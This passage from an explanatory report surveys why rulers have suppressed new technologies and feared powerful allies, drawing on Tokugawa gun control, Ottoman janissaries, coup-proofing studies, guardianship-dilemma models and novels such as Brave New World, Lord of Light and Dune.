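The Austrian regime refused industry but still faced a revolution in Vienna in 1848. The government then freed the peasants and began to promote industry. Russia changed course after it lost the Crimean War in 1856. Kankrin's remedy for restless subjects had left the army without a railway to the front. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, concluded that a backward country was open to attack, so he freed the serfs, reformed the courts and built railways on a large scale. Kankrin's worry about unrest had been reasonable,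 since industrial workers went on strike across Russia in 1902 and 1903 and took part in the revolution of 1905.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers for the warlords fighting over the country. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who finished unifying the country, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears and guns. He promised that the metal would be used for nails and bolts in a great statue of the Buddha, and that this would benefit the farmers in the next life. In the same edict, he also said that armed farmers were slow to pay their taxes and liable to revolt.

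After Hideyoshi's death, the Tokugawa family held power as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made their treatment of guns famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He describes how the first Tokugawa shogun gathered the leading gunsmiths in one town in 1607 and required official approval for every order. The government approved few orders except its own, and many smiths went back to making swords. Perrin thought the rulers could safely restrict guns because Japan was hard to invade, and that they wanted to because a farmer with a gun could kill a samurai who had trained with the sword all his life. He had nuclear weapons in mind and hoped to show that a country can give up a weapon it already has.

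Historians of Japan have mostly rejected the idea that the country gave up guns. The shogun and the great lords kept guns in their armouries, and samurai went on studying gunnery. The shogun's forces used guns heavily against Christian rebels at Shimabara in 1637 and 1638. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside where farmers owned many guns and used them, with official permission, against the boar and deer that ate their crops. On this view, Japan kept its guns but lost most of its demand for better ones when the wars stopped.

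The critics have the stronger case on the facts, though part of Perrin's argument holds up. The Tokugawa did put gunsmiths under their command and control who could own a gun, which in this report's terms is subordination of a technology rather than suppression. The policy seems to have served them well. Their real rivals were the great lords, who had their own armies, and none of them overthrew the shogun for more than two centuries. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the shoguns limited foreign trade for similar reasons, since it could have enriched those lords. The drawback was that Japan still relied mainly on matchlocks when American steam warships entered Tokyo Bay in 1853.

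### Japan under foreign threat

Japan's leaders had watched Britain defeat China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, so they understood the threat the warships posed. The Tokugawa government began to buy and copy Western weapons. Its opponents overthrew it in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor and pursued the same policy faster. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Philip Curtin's judgement that either side would probably have pursued similar reforms. To stay in power, the victors adopted a constitution on the Prussian model, with an upper house reserved largely for the ruling elite.

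They also had to deal with the samurai, who received hereditary stipends for military service the state no longer needed. When the government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it took over these payments, which consumed about a third of its revenue. It treated the lords generously, letting them keep about a tenth of their domains' income and taking over their debts. Most samurai did worse. In 1876 the government made them exchange their stipends for interest-bearing bonds worth about 174 million yen, roughly three years of state revenue, shared among more than 300,000 people. For many of the poorer samurai, the interest was far less than the old stipend. The government also banned samurai from wearing swords in public.

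Some samurai revolted. The largest revolt, in Satsuma in 1877, cost the government about 42 million yen to put down, and it paid largely by printing money. The price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, so the bonds bought much less than their holders had expected. This was another case of the commitment problem, because once the samurai had exchanged their stipends for bonds and lost the war, they could not make the state protect the bonds' value. The buy-out still succeeded because the government by then had a conscript army and did not need the samurai's consent.

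The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor offers a general theory of such reversals in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016). New technology costs money and creates losers, who use politics to resist it. Taylor argues that a state overcomes this resistance when its leaders fear foreign enemies, or the loss of vital imports, more than they fear their rivals at home. He calls this "creative insecurity". Acemoglu and Robinson also expect a foreign threat to reduce blocking, but Taylor puts more weight on how that threat compares with domestic ones.

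That balance helps explain the cases in which foreign threat did not produce reform. Sultan Selim III began to modernise the Ottoman army and its finances in 1792, mainly because he feared Russia. The janissaries and the clerics deposed him in 1807. China had lost the Opium War, so it had even more warning than Japan, yet it industrialised far more slowly. Its Manchu rulers were descended from foreign conquerors and faced constant disorder at home. Both the Ottoman Empire and China can be fitted to Taylor's theory by saying that their rulers faced greater danger at home than abroad. That explanation is open to the same charge of hindsight as Acemoglu and Robinson's model, unless someone measures the two fears beforehand, for instance by comparing how many soldiers a ruler kept on the border with how many he kept near the palace.

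### A statistical test

Researchers have found it easier to measure resistance from businesses than fear among rulers. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) uses data on the spread of 20 technologies in 23 countries over about two centuries. Nobody has good records of lobbying over such a period, so Comin and Hobijn look for it indirectly. Producers of an old technology have a reason to lobby against a new one only if the two compete closely, as telegraphs did with telephones and trains did with lorries. The telegraph was so much faster than a courier that no regulation could have saved the couriers. If lobbying matters, political institutions that make it easy should slow the spread of the telephone more than that of the telegraph.

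Comin and Hobijn measure each technology's spread by figures such as telephones per person or the share of ships with engines. They compare countries using the same technology in the same period, and allow for income, schooling and electricity supply. As they predicted, democracy and effective courts helped technologies with a close competitor more than they helped others, and military rule harmed them more. A legislature that answered to nobody else also harmed them more, presumably because lobbyists had fewer people to win over. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the effect of lobbying equals about half of the variation in how far technologies with a close competitor had spread.

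That is a large effect, but some of the results are fragile. The result for courts disappears under several of the paper's checks. In estimates based only on changes within each country over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fall by about half and are no longer clearly different from zero. The result for legislatures holds up.

Acemoglu and Robinson claim that people who lose only money seldom stop a major change. In Comin and Hobijn's study, such people delayed change but did not stop it. As Comin and Hobijn point out, the study does not test the fear of losing power, so it cannot show whether that fear matters more or less than lost profits.

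The two motives can be hard to tell apart. China had 829 kilometres of railway by the end of the nineteenth century. Japan, with about a twenty-fifth of the area, had reached that length ten years earlier. Comin and Hobijn blame the owners of river junks and the officials who profited from sending the rice tax by canal. Japan had no navigable rivers, so railways there faced no such opposition, and the government had built more than 60 per cent of the network by 1885. Acemoglu and Robinson blame the Chinese dynasty's desire to keep control, which led it to bar foreigners from building lines. But the officials who profited from the canals were part of the governing elite, so both explanations may describe the same people.

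Comin and Hobijn's other example counts against Taylor's argument. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s. Then the military took control of the government, and domestic producers persuaded it to keep out foreign investors who had better equipment. Japan fell behind again and did not catch up until about 1960. Few governments have been as preoccupied with foreign enemies as Japan's was in those years. The war must explain part of the gap, but a government that feels threatened may protect its own suppliers instead of buying the best technology.

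### Why the famous cases mislead

Anyone who collects famous cases of suppressed technology will find political motives everywhere, even if politics made no difference. Suppose rulers face 200 inventions, 100 that threaten their power and 100 that don't, and refuse ten of each. They are no more likely to refuse a threatening invention than a harmless one. But a historian who writes about the ten threatening inventions they refused will find a ruler who feared the invention every time. To learn whether the threat mattered, the historian would also need to study the 90 threatening inventions that rulers allowed, which few books cover.

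How long a suppression lasts also affects whether anyone remembers it. If a ruler destroys an invention completely, as the emperor does in Petronius's story, there may be nothing left to record. If he gives up after a few years, the episode looks like an ordinary delay. The famous cases tend to be long refusals that eventually failed, which makes it seem that suppression always fails.

Military defeat similarly affects which refusals of technology are remembered. Nicholas I's railway policy attracts attention because Russia lost the Crimean War, and Tokugawa gun control does because an American fleet later forced Japan to open its ports. This makes refusal look more disastrous than it may have been on average, as plenty of states that readily adopted new weapons also lost their wars.

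Some cases are also famous because they are useful to their tellers. The story of the sultans' ban gave Europeans an explanation for Ottoman decline, and Perrin's account of the samurai gave hope to opponents of nuclear weapons. Such stories spread whether or not they are accurate, so the most quotable ones need especially careful checking.

Comin and Hobijn avoid part of the problem by starting from a list of technologies instead of a list of refusals. But their 23 countries are all leading industrial economies, which leaves out most of the places where blocking may have done lasting harm. All 20 technologies also eventually spread widely, so their data could not include an invention that a ruler had successfully suppressed.

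## Why is a powerful ally a danger to the ruler who needs it?

Rulers who refused railways or printing could often stay in power for decades, but few could have done so without an army. This creates the guardianship dilemma, because an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to seize power. A minister who runs the government or a foreign king who lends troops poses much the same problem.

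### Machiavelli on other people's soldiers

Niccolò Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* soon after the Medici family took over Florence and dismissed him from his government post in 1512. In it he gives a rule that he says hardly ever fails: "whoever is the cause of another becoming powerful, is ruined himself" (Luigi Ricci's translation, 1909). He reasons that people raise others to power by cunning or by force, and that the person they raise distrusts them because he has seen them use it and expects them to use it again.

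Machiavelli's example is Louis XII of France, who conquered Milan in 1499. Many small Italian states feared the Pope or Venice and would have stayed loyal to Louis for protection. Instead of protecting them, he helped Pope Alexander VI take the Romagna, a region in central Italy, and shared the kingdom of Naples with Spain, which was strong enough to drive him out. Machiavelli prefers the approach of the Romans, who fought the kings Philip and Antiochus in Greece to avoid fighting them later in Italy. He compares such dangers to a fever, which is easy to cure early on, when it is hard to recognise, but hard to cure by the time it is obvious.

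Machiavelli applies the same reasoning to generals in his chapters on hired soldiers. A mercenary captain without ability will lose the war, and an able one will pursue his own greatness, perhaps at his employer's expense. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice, but after winning he joined the Venetians against his employers and became duke of Milan. Venice's own captain, Carmagnola, beat Milan and then seemed to lose interest in the war. The Venetians no longer expected him to win them anything, but they feared that he would take their conquests with him if they dismissed him, so they killed him. According to Machiavelli, the captains who followed gave Venice reason to fear defeat, and in 1509 it lost most of its mainland territory in a single battle.

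Machiavelli considers auxiliaries, troops lent by another ruler, worse than mercenaries. Mercenaries need time and a good opportunity to turn on their employer, because he assembled and pays them and their captain does not gain full authority over them at once. Auxiliaries arrive united and already obeying someone else. The ruler who borrows them is defeated if they lose and at their mercy if they win. A Byzantine emperor brought 10,000 Turks into Greece to fight his neighbours, and they refused to leave when the war ended.

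Machiavelli therefore advises a prince to rely on his own men. He admires Cesare Borgia, the Pope's son, who replaced French auxiliaries with mercenaries under the Orsini family. Borgia then lured the Orsini leaders to a meeting, seized them and raised his own troops. But a native general can be as ambitious as a foreign one, so Machiavelli says a prince should lead his army in person and a republic should restrain its generals by law. This advice works if the prince can fight or the republic's army obeys the law.

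### The guardianship dilemma

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) models Machiavelli's problem. A ruler chooses a general and decides how many soldiers and weapons to give him. The general's strength, s, is his competence multiplied by these resources. The ruler's own guard has strength 1, and the enemy, foreign or domestic, has strength T. The general defeats the enemy with probability s/(s + T) and would win a coup against the ruler with probability s/(s + 1).

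The dilemma follows from these two fractions. Against an enemy of strength 4, raising s from 1 to 4 increases the army's chance of victory from 0.2 to 0.5, but it also increases a coup's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik, in which coups made up more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

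But a general who could win a coup may still not want one, because he would then have to face the enemy himself. When officers overthrew Mali's president in 2012, they inherited the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting. In the model, a loyal general receives a benefit b if the army defeats the enemy. A general who seizes power receives 1 if he wins both the coup and the war, and the attempt costs him c whatever happens. If he loses either fight, he receives no benefit. His two expected payoffs are

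loyalty: b × s/(s + T)

coup: [s/(s + 1)] × [s/(s + T)] − c.

He stays loyal if

T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)].

With the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their graphs (b = 0.25 and c = 0.30), a general of strength 3 who faces an enemy of strength 1 expects a payoff of 0.19 from loyalty and 0.26 from a coup, so he rebels. If the enemy's strength is 4, he expects 0.11 from loyalty and 0.02 from a coup, so he stays loyal.

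A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can therefore always prevent a coup by choosing the right size of army. In the graphs, the most competent general available is 16 times as competent as the ruler. The ruler wants to give him a strength of 3 against the weaker enemy but can safely allow only about 2.2, which lowers the chance of winning the war from 0.75 to 0.69. Against the stronger enemy, the ruler can safely allow the desired strength of 4, because the general would not rebel with less than about 4.5.

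A ruler risks a coup when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler is sure the enemy is strong and gives the general a force of strength 4. If the enemy turns out to be weak, the general rebels. If the ruler instead underestimates a strong enemy and provides a force of only 2.2, the general stays loyal but has a 0.35 chance of winning instead of 0.5. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the danger causes coups, rather than the danger itself.

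Some evidence fits this conclusion. McMahon and Slantchev cite one study that found fewer coups in countries at war and another that found fewer during international crises. A war makes the danger plain to everyone, as their model requires. But war also sends many officers to the front, far from the palace, which would reduce coups even if the model were wrong.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds to the earlier model a general's option to betray the ruler by staying in barracks while a crowd or a rebel army overthrows him. The Egyptian army did roughly this in February 2011, when it declined to save President Hosni Mubarak, and it kept its privileges after he fell.

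McMahon and Slantchev assume that the general loses everything if the ruler's enemies win, so a strong enemy keeps him loyal, but Paine points out that competent armies often survive a change of regime. In the example with both strengths at 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 to the general and a coup 0.10. If he could expect even 0.2 under the new government (an illustrative figure, not Paine's), he would do better to stand aside. A competent army might then be no use to the ruler in the crisis for which he built it. Paine concludes that competent officers fight for a ruler only against radical movements that threaten the whole elite, themselves included, and that rulers should choose competence over loyalty only when they face such an enemy.

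Paine's assumption fits popular uprisings better, since a new government usually needs soldiers. McMahon and Slantchev's assumption fits a war with an invader who wants to destroy the army.

### Able ministers and loyal ones

Ministers present rulers with a loyalty-competence trade-off, because the ability that makes a minister useful also helps him judge when betrayal is likely to succeed. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), whose title refers to the chief ministers of Muslim rulers. Gehlbach, a political scientist building on their work, calls it the first such model. In the model, enemies who want to overthrow the ruler need the vizier to help them or at least not to intervene. Some enemies are strong and others are weak. A vizier who sides with a weak one is likely to die for it, and a competent vizier is better at telling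 them apart.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the ruler may prefer a minister with worse judgement. Suppose that one plot in four is strong enough to succeed if the minister joins it. His present post is worth 1 to him, joining a successful plot is worth 3, and joining a failed one is worth nothing. A minister who cannot tell the plots apart expects 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from joining, which is less than his post is worth, so he stays loyal. If his judgement is right 80 per cent of the time, a plot that looks strong to him is strong with probability 0.57. Joining it is worth about 1.7, so he betrays the ruler. If his accuracy is below 60 per cent, he stays loyal even when a plot looks strong, because joining it is worth less to him than his post.

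A secure ruler can employ more capable ministers. If only one plot in ten could succeed, a minister would stay loyal until his accuracy reached about 82 per cent. This matches Egorov and Sonin's main conclusion that weak and vulnerable dictators are the ones who choose mediocre ministers.

The ruler could instead pay an able minister enough to keep him loyal. But the minister has to trust the ruler to keep paying, and threats of punishment work only if the ruler survives the plot. Appointing a complete fool doesn't solve the problem either, because he cannot tell a real danger from a false alarm and wastes money on both. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the model's co-authors, describes it as a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but often doesn't help with precise estimates or forecasts.

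McMahon and Slantchev reject the trade-off between loyalty and competence, objecting that Egorov and Sonin define competence as skill in judging the enemy and leave out skill in defeating him. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler pays for the army's resources but not for the general's competence. An incompetent general with a large budget would cost as much as an able one and be less useful, so the ruler does best to hire the ablest general from a privileged group and limit the size of the general's army.

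McMahon and Slantchev test this on Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Saddam invaded Iran in 1980 with politically reliable commanders, many of whom proved incompetent. He replaced them, and the army improved. If he had tolerated able generals only because he was losing, he would presumably have removed them after the war ended in 1988. McMahon and Slantchev traced the 27 men other than Saddam who had served in the high command in 1987 or 1988. Over the next two years or so, 11 kept their posts and 8 were promoted. Two retired, two died, and the fate of four is unknown.

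This is decent evidence against a wholesale purge, although a promotion can also move a popular general away from his troops. One of the two deaths was listed as an accident, which is hard to interpret in Saddam's Iraq. His popular defence minister and brother-in-law, Adnan Khairallah, died in a helicopter crash in 1989, and many Iraqis suspected that Saddam had arranged it. The generals who survived until 1988 had also shown over eight years that they were loyal as well as able, and a ruler choosing a new general does not have that information.

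The trade-off is probably more severe for ministers and police chiefs than for generals, because a ruler can give an able general fewer tanks but cannot easily limit what an able minister knows. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers another reason rulers choose incompetent subordinates. A mediocre official has more reason than a talented one to defend the present ruler, because he owes his position to that ruler and has less hope of serving the next.

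### Coup-proofing

Political scientists call the measures rulers take against their own armies coup-proofing. A ruler can set up a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a party militia, to balance the army. *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias* (Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell 2016) argues that governments arm irregular groups partly for this reason, despite the risks. A ruler can also purge officers or move them before they gain a following, divide the command so that neighbouring units may communicate only through the capital, and plant informers and political officers in the ranks.

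Statistical studies suggest that such measures give rulers some protection. Jonathan Powell (2012) found that institutional coup-proofing, such as parallel forces, made coups both rarer and less likely to succeed. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), however, Erica De Bruin found that rival forces made coups more likely to fail but did not deter officers from trying, and that creating a new force raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. Soldiers who see the ruler building a force to replace them have reason to act before it is ready.

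The evidence on fighting strength is worse for rulers. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) studied wars between states from 1965 to 1999 and found that an army fought less effectively the more its government had done to coup-proof it, compared with the enemy's government. Officers cannot coordinate an attack if the ruler has forbidden them to talk to one another, and they will not show initiative if they fear a purge.

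Cause and effect are hard to separate in such studies, because the rulers who do most to guard against coups tend to govern divided countries whose armies might fight badly anyway. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) compares the armies that North and South Vietnam raised from the same nation between 1954 and 1975. Talmadge traces the difference in how well they fought to their governments' practices in promotion, training, command and information, which she traces to the threats each government feared. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, feared his own officers and promoted men he trusted. His army fought poorly, and in 1963 his generals overthrew and killed him.

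### The janissaries

The Ottoman sultans tried to create soldiers who could have no ambitions of their own. They founded the janissary corps in the fourteenth century and later filled it by taking boys from Christian families, mainly in the Balkans. The boys converted to Islam, trained for years and legally became the sultan's slaves. They lived in barracks, drew regular pay and could not marry during service. They had no lands or powerful relatives, so they depended entirely on the sultan. Machiavelli thought the arrangement worked because the sultan's servants were all slaves and therefore hard to corrupt.

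Yet only a year or so before Machiavelli wrote this, the janissaries had forced Sultan Bayezid II to give up the throne to his son Selim. (Machiavelli does say in a later chapter that the sultan has to keep his soldiers contented.) Their isolation made them loyal to the dynasty and to one another, but loyalty to the dynasty didn't stop them from backing one prince against another. They had learned their bargaining power early, when they rioted over their wages in 1446 and won a rise. New sultans also paid them a bonus on taking the throne, which gave them a financial interest in a change of ruler.

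In 1622 Osman II, who blamed the janissaries for a disappointing campaign in Poland, prepared to leave for Mecca. A rumour spread that he meant to raise a new army in the provinces to replace them. The janissaries deposed him, and he was dead within days. Over the next two centuries they took part in the revolts that brought down Ibrahim, Mehmed IV, Mustafa II, Ahmed III and Selim III.

During the same period, the Janissaries became less useful in war. The corps grew from about 8,000 men in the 1520s to more than 37,000 in 1609. Its members began to marry, enrol their sons and open shops. By the early nineteenth century, the payroll listed more than 100,000 names, but many belonged to craftsmen or investors who had bought the right to a soldier's wage. The corps resisted European drill because it would have exposed how few of its members could fight.

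The historian Baki Tezcan gives a more favourable account of the janissaries in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010). He argues that, with their roots in the city's trades, they acted as a check on the sultan in a country without a parliament. If he is right, the sultans were getting rid of a constitutional restraint as well as a bad army.

Selim III had built a rival force but had not disbanded the janissaries. His cousin Mahmud II took the throne in 1808, and within months the janissaries rebelled again and brought down his grand vizier. Mahmud had his half-brother killed, which left Mahmud as the last male of the dynasty, so the janissaries had nobody to replace him with. He then waited almost eighteen years, during which he gave command of the corps to men he trusted, won over the leading clerics and strengthened the artillery. The Greek revolt of 1821 helped him, because European-trained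 Egyptian troops succeeded against the Greeks where the janissaries had failed.

In June 1826 the janissaries rebelled against a plan to drill some of them in the European way. Mahmud called on the people of Istanbul to rally to the Prophet's banner, and his gunners shelled the barracks and set them on fire. Thousands of janissaries died in the fire or were executed, and Mahmud abolished the corps.

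Mahmud gained security. He died on the throne thirteen years later, and no military coup removed a sultan until 1876, when ministers deposed Abdülaziz with the help of troops from the new army.

The loss in fighting strength is harder to estimate. Russia attacked in 1828, before the new army was ready, and within two campaigns had taken Edirne, about 220 kilometres from Istanbul. But the Ottomans had also lost their previous three wars with Russia, when they still had the janissaries. The defeat by Egypt is stronger evidence of the loss. Mahmud's governor there, Mehmed Ali, turned against him, and in December 1832 the Egyptian army destroyed the main Ottoman force at Konya. Mahmud had no forces left to stop it, so he invited in Russian troops, the kind of auxiliaries that Machiavelli had warned against. The Russians left in 1833, after he signed a treaty that obliged him to close the Dardanelles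 to foreign warships when Russia needed it.

### When a ruler removes an ally

A ruler has reason to remove an ally, whether a general, a guard corps or a company, when the expected loss from betrayal exceeds the loss from doing without its help. He also has to count the risk that the attempt fails. Let e be the ruler's chance of surviving his other enemies for a year with the ally's help, and e′ his chance without it. Let q be the chance that the ally overthrows him during the year, and k the chance that he loses power in trying to remove it. He is safer without the ally if

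(1 − k)e′ > (1 − q)e.

Suppose e = 0.9, e′ = 0.8, q = 0.05 and k = 0.02. The ruler has a 0.855 chance of surviving the year if he keeps the ally and a 0.784 chance if he removes it, so a ruler who thought only about this year would keep it.

But suppose that the ally is growing and that next year both q and k will be 0.3. If the ruler waits, removing the ally will then be more dangerous than living with it, with a 0.56 chance of surviving the year rather than 0.63. His chance of surviving both years is 0.855 × 0.63, or about 0.54, if he waits, and 0.784 × 0.8, or about 0.63, if he strikes now. He should strike while the ally is still the smaller danger, which is the reasoning behind Machiavelli's fever. Jun Koga Sudduth (2017) found a related pattern, in which dictators tended to purge their rivals when a coup was temporarily unlikely, because they could then do so safely.

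The ally might want to promise never to use its strength against the ruler, and the ruler might promise to leave the ally alone, but the commitment problem undermines both promises. Each has a reason to act first, even if neither wanted a fight. The danger may be greatest just after a victory, when the ruler needs the ally less and the ally no longer has an enemy to fear. McMahon and Slantchev's model stops when the army meets the enemy, but they suggest that over a longer period a ruler might keep a foreign rivalry going so that his army stays loyal.

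A ruler who decides to strike such an ally has to hide his intention until he is ready. Osman II did not, and the janissaries moved against him first. In May 1826, a few weeks before he destroyed the corps, Mahmud had its senior officers sign their approval of the new drill.

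## How does speculative fiction portray rulers facing a power they cannot command?

Rulers who plan to destroy an invention or an ally seldom explain why beforehand, because the plan usually depends on secrecy, and their later explanations tend to be self-serving. Novelists can state a ruler's reasons openly. Several science fiction writers have given a ruler a power he cannot command, explained why he responds as he does, and followed the consequences at length. Because the reasoning is written out in full, its weak steps are easier to find than those in the policies of Nicholas I or Mahmud II.

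### Mustapha Mond's unused inventions

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), ten Controllers govern the world. Their state grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes from Alphas down to Epsilons, conditions each caste to enjoy its work, and hands out a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. Mustapha Mond is the Controller for Western Europe. In chapter 16, which OpenTextBC's *Brave New World* (2014) reproduces, he defends the system to three men in trouble with it. One of them, John the Savage, grew up outside it on a reservation with a volume of Shakespeare.

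In *Brave New World*, the lower castes work seven and a half hours a day. Mustapha Mond, a World Controller, says it would be simple to cut this to three or four, but that when the government put all of Ireland on a four-hour day, the only results were unrest and a large rise in soma consumption. The Inventions Office therefore holds thousands of unused plans for saving labour. The state could also synthesise all its food, but Mond says it keeps a third of the population on the land for their own sake, because farming takes longer.

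Mond then gives a different reason: "Every change is a menace to stability." Scientists may work only on the most immediate problems, and the state sends people with independent ideas to live on remote islands. Mond was once a physicist who did forbidden experiments. His superiors let him choose between an island, where he could have continued his research, and a place on the Controllers' Council, and he chose the Council. Earlier in the book, he reads a paper on biology, admires its ingenuity and forbids its publication.

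Mond's case for restricting science is stronger than his case for withholding labor-saving machines. In the novel, research went on freely until the Nine Years' War, when anthrax bombs made people ready to accept almost any control. Fear of such a war is a reason to restrict some research under any government. His argument about leisure is weaker because a state that can make a man enjoy tending a machine all day can presumably make his successors enjoy a free afternoon, and Mond never says that anyone tried. Also, the only account of the Irish experiment comes from the government that ran it.

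Mond is franker when John asks why the state doesn't make everyone an Alpha. He answers, "Because we have no wish to have our throats cut." The Controllers once gave Cyprus to 22,000 Alphas and left them to run it. All of them wanted the best jobs, and within six years they had a civil war that killed 19,000. The survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond treats this as proof that society needs its lower castes, but the experiment tested only people whom the state had bred and conditioned for Alpha work.

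It is hard to say whether Mustapha Mond, a World Controller in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, is protecting the public or himself. He keeps banned books, Shakespeare among them, and tells John that since he makes the laws he can also break them, which suggests self-interest. But he seems to get little out of office. He misses his physics and complains that happiness is a hard master, "particularly other people's happiness". He probably sincerely believes that society would fall apart without rulers like him.

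Mond also has no foreign enemies, an advantage no real ruler has had. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a threat of invasion can push a ruler to accept an innovation he would otherwise block. A Controller who shelved thousands of inventions while a neighboring country used them would soon be in the position of Nicholas I. Huxley makes world government a premise, so Mond never has to argue for it, although his policy would probably not last long without it.

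The islands are harder to believe in. Mond says it is lucky that there are so many, because he supposes he would otherwise have to kill the exiles. But he is gathering the world's most independent minds together and letting them keep thinking, and he doesn't explain what stops them from building something.

In Neal Stephenson's *Anathem* (2008), the governments of another planet have lived with this problem for more than three thousand years. After a catastrophe, they confined scholars to walled communities with few machines, and they have sacked those communities three times since. They still keep the scholars because they may need them one day. When an alien ship appears in orbit, the governments need the scholars' help, and the scholars have better terms after the crisis.

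### Gods who fear the printing press

The rulers in Roger Zelazny's *Lord of Light* (1967) have more to lose than Mond. They are the crew of a starship from Earth who settled a planet, and they use machines to move their minds into new bodies when the old ones wear out. They have taken the names and powers of Hindu gods and rule the colonists' descendants from a domed city at the pole. In a review of the novel, Yee (2001) names two parties among them: the Deicrats, who want to stay gods, and the Accelerationists, who want to spread scientific knowledge to everyone. By the time of the main story, Sam is almost the only Accelerationist left among the crew.

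In Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light*, the gods destroy people's works whenever these exceed the permitted level of technology, according to a reader's review of the same title (Aradia, 2016), which gives the printing press as an example. The gods suppress the press deliberately, as European writers accused the Ottoman sultans of doing. In the novel's greatest battle, the gods attack Keenset, a city whose inhabitants have just invented the press and the flush toilet (DD-B, 2014, *Book Note*). The gods win but lose so many of their own that their rule never recovers.

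The rulers in Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* restrict access to the machines for changing bodies. Markham (2019) explains in *Lord of Light by Roger Zelazny* that people put money into coin-operated prayer machines, and those whose accounts are healthy when their bodies wear out can have another one. Officials called the Masters of Karma search each applicant's mind first. SuperSummary's *Lord of Light* adds that they turn Accelerationists away or give them diseased bodies.

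An essay in The New Atlantis points out that these rulers have discovered the advantages of sharing a technology while still controlling it. They grant immortality on their own terms and even raise a few obedient mortals to godhood, which gives everyone else a reason to behave. Since the new bodies go to the loyal, the rulers are almost certainly sharing the technology to keep others subordinate.

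The ban on the press protects this arrangement, because cheap books would let people learn without the temples. Coşgel and colleagues suppose that printing would have weakened the Ottoman clerics in much the same way. Sam also attacks the gods' legitimacy by reviving Buddhism, which he does not himself believe. It teaches people to seek release from the world instead of a better rebirth in it, so those who accept it no longer need to please the gods to get a better body.

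Immortality also gives the gods a reason for caution that mortal rulers lack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a technology would raise a ruler's yearly income from 100 to 110 but lower his chance of keeping power each year from 0.999 to 0.998. Under the earlier formula for the value of office, V = R/(1 − δs), a ruler who values next year's income at 0.95 of this year's should allow the technology, because his office is worth 2,119 with it and 1,963 without it. A god who expects to live forever and values next year's income at 0.999 of this year's should refuse, because his office is worth 36,691 with the technology and 50,025 without it. The same would be true of any elite that really plans for centuries. British landowners had less reason to resist, because they could expect the loss of power to fall on their great-grandchildren.

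The gods lose because of their allies and enemies rather than the press. Yama, who makes their weapons, joins the rebels after his wife Kali leaves him to become Brahma, chief of the gods. Nirriti, the ship's former chaplain and still a devout Christian, raises an army against them. The god Ganesha had helped Nirriti early on because he wanted a tame enemy to frighten people with. His plan resembles the useful foreign rivalry that McMahon and Slantchev describe, but it fails because the rival grows too strong.

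Brahma accepts Sam's terms in exchange for help against Nirriti. SuperSummary lists these terms as the spread of technology, religious freedom and an end to the Masters of Karma's control over new bodies. A real ruler might well take back such concessions once the danger had passed. Zelazny avoids this commitment problem by having Brahma fatally wounded in the battle and by leaving the weapon-maker on the rebels' side.

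### Guardians who are too popular or too frightening

At the start of Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), Emperor Shaddam IV destroys a vassal, Duke Leto Atreides, because he has become too capable. Shaddam holds a galactic empire with his own elite troops, the Sardaukar, but the noble families together could match them. Leto has broken no oath, but other nobles admire him, and his officers have trained a small army that is nearly as good as the Sardaukar. The emperor grants him the desert planet Arrakis, the only source of the drug spice, and then lends disguised Sardaukar to Leto's old enemy, Baron Harkonnen, who attacks him there. Leto dies a prisoner. The emperor seems to bear him no ill will, since his daughter remembers deducing, at fourteen, that her father secretly wished the duke had been his son.

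The emperor faces a version of the guardianship dilemma in which he doesn't need the guardian. He has other troops, so he loses little protection by removing Leto, who grows more dangerous and harder to remove every year. Leto could promise never to turn his army on the throne, but nobody could hold him to that once the army was big enough. Leto suspects a trap but goes to Arrakis anyway, hoping to recruit the planet's desert people, the Fremen, before the trap closes.

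The emperor reasons well about Leto but misjudges everyone else. The nobles would unite against him if they learned that he was destroying them one at a time, and Baron Harkonnen now knows it. The baron also hopes to put his own nephew on the throne. Machiavelli would have recognised the mistake of making such a man powerful. Leto's son Paul escapes, wins over the Fremen, defeats the Sardaukar with their help and takes the throne by threatening to destroy the spice.

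Herbert gives Paul supernatural foresight, so the emperor's defeat is weak evidence that striking early is a bad policy. The emperor's oversight is more realistic, because a ruler deciding whether to kill an ally may overlook the ally's heirs and friends.

In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, nobody in the empire has a computer. Thousands of years earlier, people destroyed their thinking machines in a holy war called the Butlerian Jihad, and scripture still forbids "a machine in the likeness of a human mind". An old woman from the Bene Gesserit, an influential sisterhood, tells the protagonist, Paul, that people had handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other men with machines enslave them. Like Carvalho, she thinks the danger lies partly with whoever controls the machines.

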